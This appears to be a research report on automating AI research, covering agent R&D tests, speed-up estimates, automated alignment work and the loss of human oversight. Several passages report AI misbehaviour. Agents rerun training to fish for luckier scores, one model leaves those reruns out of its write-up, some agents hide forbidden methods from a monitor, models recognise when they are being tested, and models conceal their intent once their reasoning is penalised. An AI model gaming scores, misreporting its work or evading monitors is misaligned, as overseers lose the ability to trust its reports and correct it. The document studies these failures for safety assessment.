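Two tests in 2026 examined whether agents can do the parts of research that companies still leave to people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, self-distillation policy optimisation, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch AI cut OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off from the internet, gave each 3,000 hours of chip time, and asked them for a method that would beat a strong existing baseline.

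Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Sol's method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, while Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. A measure based on activity would count these reruns as research.

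Newer models did better but still fell short of the original paper. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, scored highest by partially reconstructing the published method, which it did not credit. If it was trained on the paper, its incomplete reconstruction suggests that it has trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Epoch AI tested only one invention, and a different one might have been easier or harder to match.

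In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere published a test of more open-ended work, which they summarise in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to write their own papers. The human authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had web access, chips and $3,000 to spend on model use.

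The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, set up the machines and run hundreds of experiments without help, so the engineering was not the problem. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or synthetic data, and never fundamentally changed course. Neither agent spent even half of its budget. When AI review tools pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

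Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI system had written them, may have preferred their own approach. The organisers also acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement. The larger problem is that both tests measured how agents perform alone. A company could still double its research speed with agents that fail these tests if its researchers choose the questions and notice when an approach has stopped working.

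### Fourteen possible metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could track. Some concern the speed of research, and others whether people can still oversee it.

| Metric | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Whether agents could take over parts of the work | How they cope with long, messy projects |
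| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results for other tasks or for people with other skills |
| Staged sabotage by an agent under instructions | How often the company's oversight catches it | Whether agents would try it unprompted |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | How much oversight a model needs | Behaviour in real work, especially if the model recognises the test |
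| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast AI is progressing | Why, or whether the best possible score is rising |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers feel that AI helps | The actual gain |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences the big choices | Whether those choices are good |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing work to supervising it | The quality of the work, or the mental effort |
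| Defects in AI-generated work | Whether review is keeping up | Defects that nobody has found |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Attempts that went undetected |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the work | Automation that makes the remaining people more valuable |
| Division of computing power | A shift towards running agents internally | Whether automation or the market caused it |
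| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from labour to machines | Whether the cause was simply bigger training runs or dearer chips |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | How much autonomy the company formally allows | What happens in practice |

Researchers' use of time may be the most useful metric for the bottleneck formula, because it would help show which work still takes people's time. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score tracks progress most directly, but it can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. Most of the metrics also record automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend might appear too late to do much about it. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent groups check the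 results.

### Estimates of the speed-up

METR's study of Anthropic is the most serious public attempt at an overall estimate, and thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

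This change in the pace of progress is not quite the same as the research speed-up, because other things changed too. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. But Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI could be somewhat higher.

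Staff gave much larger figures in informal polls and interviews. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May 2026, METR had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The two numbers do not strictly conflict, because by the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would double the overall pace.

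An OpenAI survey asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents make the remaining people about 1.7 times as productive. This question is better than asking staff to choose a multiplier, because people may think harder about losing colleagues, but the answers are still guesses about a hypothetical trade.

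METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives some reason to worry about the index. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration, so estimates that use only public information may be too low.

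In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the company's redactions of METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

The evidence from OpenAI suggests a smaller change. On the company's internal version of the same index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and the versions of the index differ, but OpenAI's figure is only about 17% higher, while agent use grew many times over. OpenAI also measures how well its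 models predict text, and this improved much faster in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, drew a bolder conclusion in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's unanimous forecast is that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. The forecast requires much more than a doubled pace, since agents would also have to take over the work that people still do. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it was not confident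 in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### Automated coding or self-improvement?

Sceptics accept that agents do a lot of useful coding but doubt that this amounts to self-improvement. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts quick gains where success is easy to check, such as making an existing system run faster, but does not expect them to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. It notes that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the work that suits AI would have only a small effect on overall progress.

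Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the most dramatic forecasts. It says the tasks agents can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's October figures are consistent with this. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, their time horizon in everyday research is probably only a few hours, whereas METR's strictest scoring gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of more than eleven hours.

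One reply is that "only coding" covers a lot of AI research. Hyperdimensional describes AI research as largely optimising complex software and designing and testing training experiments, and argues that much of this reduces to software engineering. Clark, replying to a reader of the newsletter Import AI, adds that even if agents improve only at engineering, companies will move faster and need less labour. Clark concedes that there is little evidence that AI produces the rare insights that transform a field.

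Both sides could be right about the present. If coding and running experiments took up two-thirds of research time, automating them completely could at most triple the speed of research, and METR's estimate of a doubling is well within that limit. A doubling is enough to matter for safeguards, even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. For a much larger speedup, agents would have to get better at choosing questions and judging results, where they were weak in tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

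There are early signs that AI is beginning to contribute research ideas at OpenAI. The company's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

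## What automated AI research could be good for

Supporters of automated AI research expect three main benefits: cheaper and more capable models, better defences against dangerous AI, and faster alignment research. It makes sense to estimate these separately, because they go to different people and a delay would reduce some benefits much more than others.

### Cheaper and more capable models

The most obvious benefit is better AI for the same money. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the two-month-old GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Customers and OpenAI both benefit from this, and criminals may too if they can get around the safeguards.

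An assessor can measure this benefit by tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score. Automation accounts for only part of any decline, since prices were also falling when people did nearly all the research.

Waiting a year before automating research would delay new models by less than a year, because people would keep working in the meantime. Suppose a model would take people L years to develop without AI, and automation makes research s times faster. If the company automates now, the model arrives in L/s years. If it waits a year first, it does one year's worth of work at the old pace and the rest at the faster pace, so the model arrives in 1 + (L − 1)/s years. The difference is

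delay = 1 − 1/s years

for any model that is at least a year of unassisted work away. The delay is about three months at a research speed-up of 1.3, six months at 2, and eight months at 3.

For most uses, a delay means people get the same benefit a few months later. Medicine is an important exception, because a patient who dies during the delay never gets the benefit. A company that waits alone could also lose much of its business to competitors, but the public would lose less, since customers could buy the competitors' models.

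### Defence against dangerous AI

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist calls defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly (Pachocki, 2026). Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Somebody could also train an agent to do harm, and it might go further than its operator intended. Pachocki thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

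Attackers have already used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. To test what newer models can do, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A real network might be harder to breach, because the simulation had no human defenders and a technical error gave the models extra access at the start, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* explains. But AISI thinks that models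 anyone can download may have comparable abilities in 2027.

Almost everyone would gain from better cyber defences, including people who never use AI. One way to measure the gain is to count the security flaws that defenders fix before attackers can use them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which is limited to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. To judge the benefit, an assessor would also want to know how many of these flaws Firefox's developers repaired, how soon users installed the repairs, and whether attackers would have found the same flaws anyway.

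If attackers can download a model as good as Astra in 2027, waiting a year could use up the defenders' whole head start. However, that head start comes from models that already exist. Pachocki writes that there is a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems. This is a good reason to give those models to defenders now, but a weaker reason to let agents build the next generation. Much of the advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave after the Zero Energy test, such as repairing flaws within hours and taking outdated systems offline, doesn't require smarter AI.

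Defenders may still need smarter models later, once attackers have today's best. But a developer that trains a smarter model for defence creates another model that could cause harm. OpenAI's unreleased models took part in the Hugging Face breach. Pachocki accepts that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and expects that no developer can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

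### The automated safety researcher

The third benefit could matter most because better alignment would make advanced AI less dangerous. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that people are too slow and too few to do it quickly. AI systems that matched the best human experts at alignment research could do this work at least as well as people alone, and much faster.

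If a developer delays automated alignment research for a year but continues its other automated research, alignment researchers fall further behind advances in capabilities. Delaying all automated research may not set them back, because capabilities would also advance more slowly.

The hope is that an automated AI researcher would also be an automated safety researcher. For that to make the world safer, four things have to be true:

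1. Agents can do useful alignment work.
2. People can tell good results from bad ones.
3. Enough computing power goes to the work.
4. The results arrive before the dangers they address.

### Can agents do useful alignment work?

Automated AI researchers can mitigate alignment failures when there is a good test for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures in small open models.

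Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, choose a method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests. All the agents could see the scores and build on each other's methods.

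The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

For example, a method that raises a model's score from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test results using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

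Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method on each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
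| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
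| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in Petri too, an automated audit in which another AI system creates new situations to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed more than 80% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly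 150 attempts, so luck may have inflated it. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues found that fixing each of the ten failures lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The experiment was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's abilities, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

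Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what a developer would do, having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, although the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

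Anthropic's earlier project on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones provides similar evidence. Anthropic reports that its agents closed 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000. Results on that problem could also be scored automatically.

### Can people tell good results from bad?

Much alignment research has no such score, so somebody has to judge whether it is any good. For example, to find out whether a model is deceiving its developers, researchers first have to decide what would count as evidence of its intentions.

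*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI could be that judge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points above the other, and models had to pick the one that researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs. *TASTE* estimates that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%.

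Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 did barely better than chance. Some results suggest that models could improve. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on each answer, and it reached 69% on proposals that addressed different research questions. However, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents, scored near chance. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, but greater general ability has not obviously helped.

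The results are also discouraging about human judgment. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 77% only after the researchers had talked and Baig and colleagues had removed the less clear-cut cases. Even then, the labels are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal was better.

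AI-written research may be especially hard to judge because it can look better than it is. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with human papers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

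Bad judgement could cause harm as well as waste time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce a safety case that convinces people a badly misaligned system is safe. This could happen even if the agents weren't sabotaging the research. If they made similar mistakes across many studies and reviewers missed them, all the studies could support the same false conclusion.

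Models do much better when their results have a clear score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems and let them choose which experiments to run, while a separate agent did all the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each problem to reach the same result, though the uncertainty was large. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much. The two experiments measured different skills, so their scores are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that a developer can rely on agents to improve a score long before it can rely on them to identify which safety problems are worth studying.

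Even when the score is clear, someone needs to check how the agents achieved it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents retested the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of these attempts were included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

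### Will the work get enough computing power?

Agents could relieve the shortage of alignment researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising alignment ideas than researchers to pursue them. Once agents can pursue all of these ideas, chips will be the scarce resource, and safety teams will have to compete for them with the teams that make models more capable.

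In the experiments on small models, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. Harder problems could cost far more. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for two days, testing 150 possible fixes would take one machine 300 days, or 150 machines two days.

Developers' promises of computing power for safety research are not strong evidence that safety teams will get it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team doing this research less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Pachocki now writes that developers must focus automated research on new alignment methods, but he sets no minimum share of computing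 power for that work.

An assessor would therefore need figures from inside the company. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the automation of safety and capability research separately, for instance by asking both kinds of team how much AI helps them. They also suggest that governments confidentially collect data on computing power. "Safety research" would need a careful definition, since a company could otherwise count work that mainly makes its products more useful.

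### Will the results arrive in time?

In June 2026, three months before Pachocki's essay, Lermen's independent paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* set out the main reason to doubt it. Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, because capability research has clear metrics. An agent can give a new model a set of coding problems and count the correct answers, and the model can't fake being good at them. But a model can fake good behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested. Lermen cites an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in which researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%.

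Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that no test can settle, such as what a system should do when the people in charge of it give conflicting instructions.

Chen and colleagues' results show that Lermen's argument doesn't apply to all alignment research, since ten important failures have usable metrics. But they share Lermen's underlying concern, suggesting that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because the most serious failures could take days of work to appear. Pachocki also writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

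An example with invented numbers shows why the difference in speed matters. Suppose a dangerous capability is 18 months away at the present pace, and a safeguard against it needs 12 months of work.

| What the developer automates | Danger arrives | Safeguard arrives | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Both, and both go twice as fast | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
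| Both, but capability research goes 2 times as fast and safety research 1.3 times | 9 months | 9.2 months | None |
| Safety research only, which goes 1.3 times as fast | 18 months | 9.2 months | 8.8 months |

Automating everything makes the safeguard arrive sooner in both cases, but it leaves less time to spare, even when safety research speeds up as much as capability research. If the safeguard were already going to arrive too late, an equal speed-up would shorten the dangerous period but not prevent it. The developer does best by automating only the safety research.

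This separation may be difficult. Pachocki says that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with progress in AI generally. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants. Another is reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which became possible only when developers built models that reason in writing. On this view, a developer that stopped improving its models might also stop discovering how to align them.

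This history shows that some alignment methods needed new kinds of models, but it does not show that alignment improves faster when capabilities improve faster. Pachocki says that monitoring of written reasoning is becoming less reliable as models advance. Researchers also have plenty to do with existing models, as Chen and colleagues' experiments show. Pachocki does not recommend greatly accelerating AI research in the short term, and instead favours directing automated research towards alignment while coordinating to slow down development when safety requires it.

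Short delays are possible in practice. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused until new safety and security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller runs.

### How much benefit to credit today

Among the possible benefits of automated AI research, cheaper and more capable models deserve the most weight, because anyone can check their prices and many of their scores. METR's estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's research about 1.8 times as fast as before. At that speed-up, waiting a year to automate would delay later models by about five months. An assessor could count those five months of earlier access as a benefit, but should subtract the harm from attackers also getting better tools earlier.

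An assessor could count the flaws that defenders have repaired with a model's help as a benefit for defence. This evidence mostly supports giving trusted defenders early access to existing models. To credit automated research as well, an assessor would need evidence that existing models are not enough, such as successful attacks on organisations that use the best of them.

Chen and colleagues' experiments justify counting a modest benefit to alignment from inexpensive fixes to failures that researchers can already measure. Assessors should give this benefit more weight if the fixes keep working in full-size models after further training. For now, they should give almost no weight to possible progress on alignment problems that nobody knows how to score. Agents may turn out to be good at these problems, but if assessors counted that benefit in advance, a developer could justify almost any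 risk by promising that its agents will do great safety research later. A developer could earn more weight for this benefit by having experts review safety research from agents and people without knowing which is which, and checking a year later whose findings held up.

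## When people no longer understand the research

Somebody has to be able to judge agents' work before anyone can credit them with good research or estimate the chance that the work contains a serious fault. This takes comprehension, which means that the people responsible for a piece of research understand it themselves and can show this without AI help. A developer can lose comprehension even if it keeps complete records, has a manager approve every change and can switch everything off.

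### Seeing, understanding, approving and stopping

Suppose again that an agent picks new training data to stop a chatbot from forgetting early instructions. An engineer can look up every command the agent ran and every conversation it selected, but doesn't know why those conversations help and has no say over the project. A researcher on another team invented the selection method and understands it better than anyone, but doesn't know that the agent is using it. A manager reads a one-paragraph summary, sees that the score went up, and approves the data for the next big model without looking at the data. A technician in the data centre can shut down the training run in seconds, but doesn't know what the run is for.

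The company could truthfully tell a regulator that it logs everything, employs experts on the method, requires human approval and can stop any run. But none of the people involved can tell that the new data also teaches the chatbot to obey instructions the user has withdrawn.

Being able to stop a system can even do harm if the people in charge misunderstand it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators could see their instruments and control the pumps, but they thought the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

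### Too difficult or too much

People can stop understanding research because it is too difficult. An agent might invent a training method that relies on mathematics nobody on the staff can follow, however long they study it. People can also fall behind because there is too much research, even if each piece is easy. Hiring more reviewers helps with volume but may not help with difficulty.

Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI have mostly prepared for work that is too difficult for experts to understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI could produce more work than people can oversee long before it reaches that point.

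An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Ten reviewers each read 20 changes a week, at about two hours per change, which covers all 200 changes the company produces. Then research agents raise output to 6,000 changes a week. The reviewers can now either read about 3% of the changes as carefully as before or spend four minutes on each one. To keep its old standard, the company would need 300 reviewers.

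Reading a random sample is likely to catch common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If 1% of the changes share a fault, reviewers who read 200 at random have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only one of the 6,000 changes could ruin the next model, they have a 3% chance of reading it. The company could sensibly have an AI system choose the riskiest 200 instead, but then nobody would read the dangerous changes it missed.

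Lermen makes a similar calculation for a much larger operation. Ten thousand agents working continuously would write about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, per day. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read full-time. Nobody would need to read all of it, but people would have to rely on summaries that leave out nearly everything, and AI would have to write those summaries. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. After an incident involving about 12,000 agents, the outside investigator Ryan Greenblatt said that nobody could have made sense of the records without AI, according to Inc. Russia.

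### Signs that people are losing track

Bodkin and colleagues trace the worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt with people supervising automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work, and operators step in only when something goes wrong. But operators stay skilled by doing routine work, so after a few years of watching they face the hardest situations with little recent practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

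AI can also stop people from gaining the skills in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to find faults in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

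The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
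| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who scored well might have been keener to learn anyway. The experiment also tested people learning a new library, whereas Bainbridge described experienced operators losing their skills. It used GPT-4o, an old model by now, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because they would no longer have to think about what to ask.

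Other trials also suggest that the effect on learning depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mainly among those who had asked for explanations. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, help from AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. AI can therefore improve understanding instead of damaging it. But much of the time that research agents save comes from people handing over whole tasks, which seems to be the use that teaches them least.

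To see whether reviewers are keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 collections of open-source code from 224 organisations involved in AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the later period.

People other than the author reviewed about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use throughout the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors. The bigger change was that reviewers wrote less. In early 2024 they left about four comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026 this had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with it.

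Review was weakest for the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, a pace that suggests automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30% by 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the share fell less, to about 40%. The 42 accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%.

The number of comments is a rough measure of attention and a worse measure of understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. The line counts include automatically generated files, and AI reviewers may have taken over some routine comments. Comments also fell almost as much on changes without detectable AI use. Undetected AI could explain that, since many tools leave no trace, but so could something unrelated to AI. Open-source projects also may not reflect what happens inside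 OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public evidence from inside the companies is mostly statements by their staff. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that people are becoming less able and less willing to take "true ownership" of research that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff now have to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has written, and that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Bodkin and colleagues chose these quotations to support their case, so the quotations don't show how common the experience is.

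But at least some people at Anthropic want to go further in this direction. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, described a stage of AI adoption that Anthropic was "pushing toward". Hundreds or thousands of agents would run at once, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this stage includes no check that people understand the work.

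### Reading the model's reasoning

If people can't read everything that agents produce, they can have an AI monitor look for signs of trouble. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the reasoning that modern models write before they answer or act. Suppose the agent working on the chatbot can't get its test to run and writes that it could make the test report a success anyway. A monitor flags the sentence, and a person steps in before the false result reaches anyone. Without the reasoning, the agent's change to the test might have looked like an ordinary repair.

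OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this kind of monitoring caught models subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. OpenAI also found that the method was easy to ruin. When the company penalised models for "bad thoughts" during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

Developers therefore try to reward a model for its results and leave its reasoning alone, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki says OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called monitoring a model's reasoning promising but imperfect. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues still described it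 as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

By September, Pachocki was warning that OpenAI could rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. One reason is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning, so a monitor may have nothing to read.

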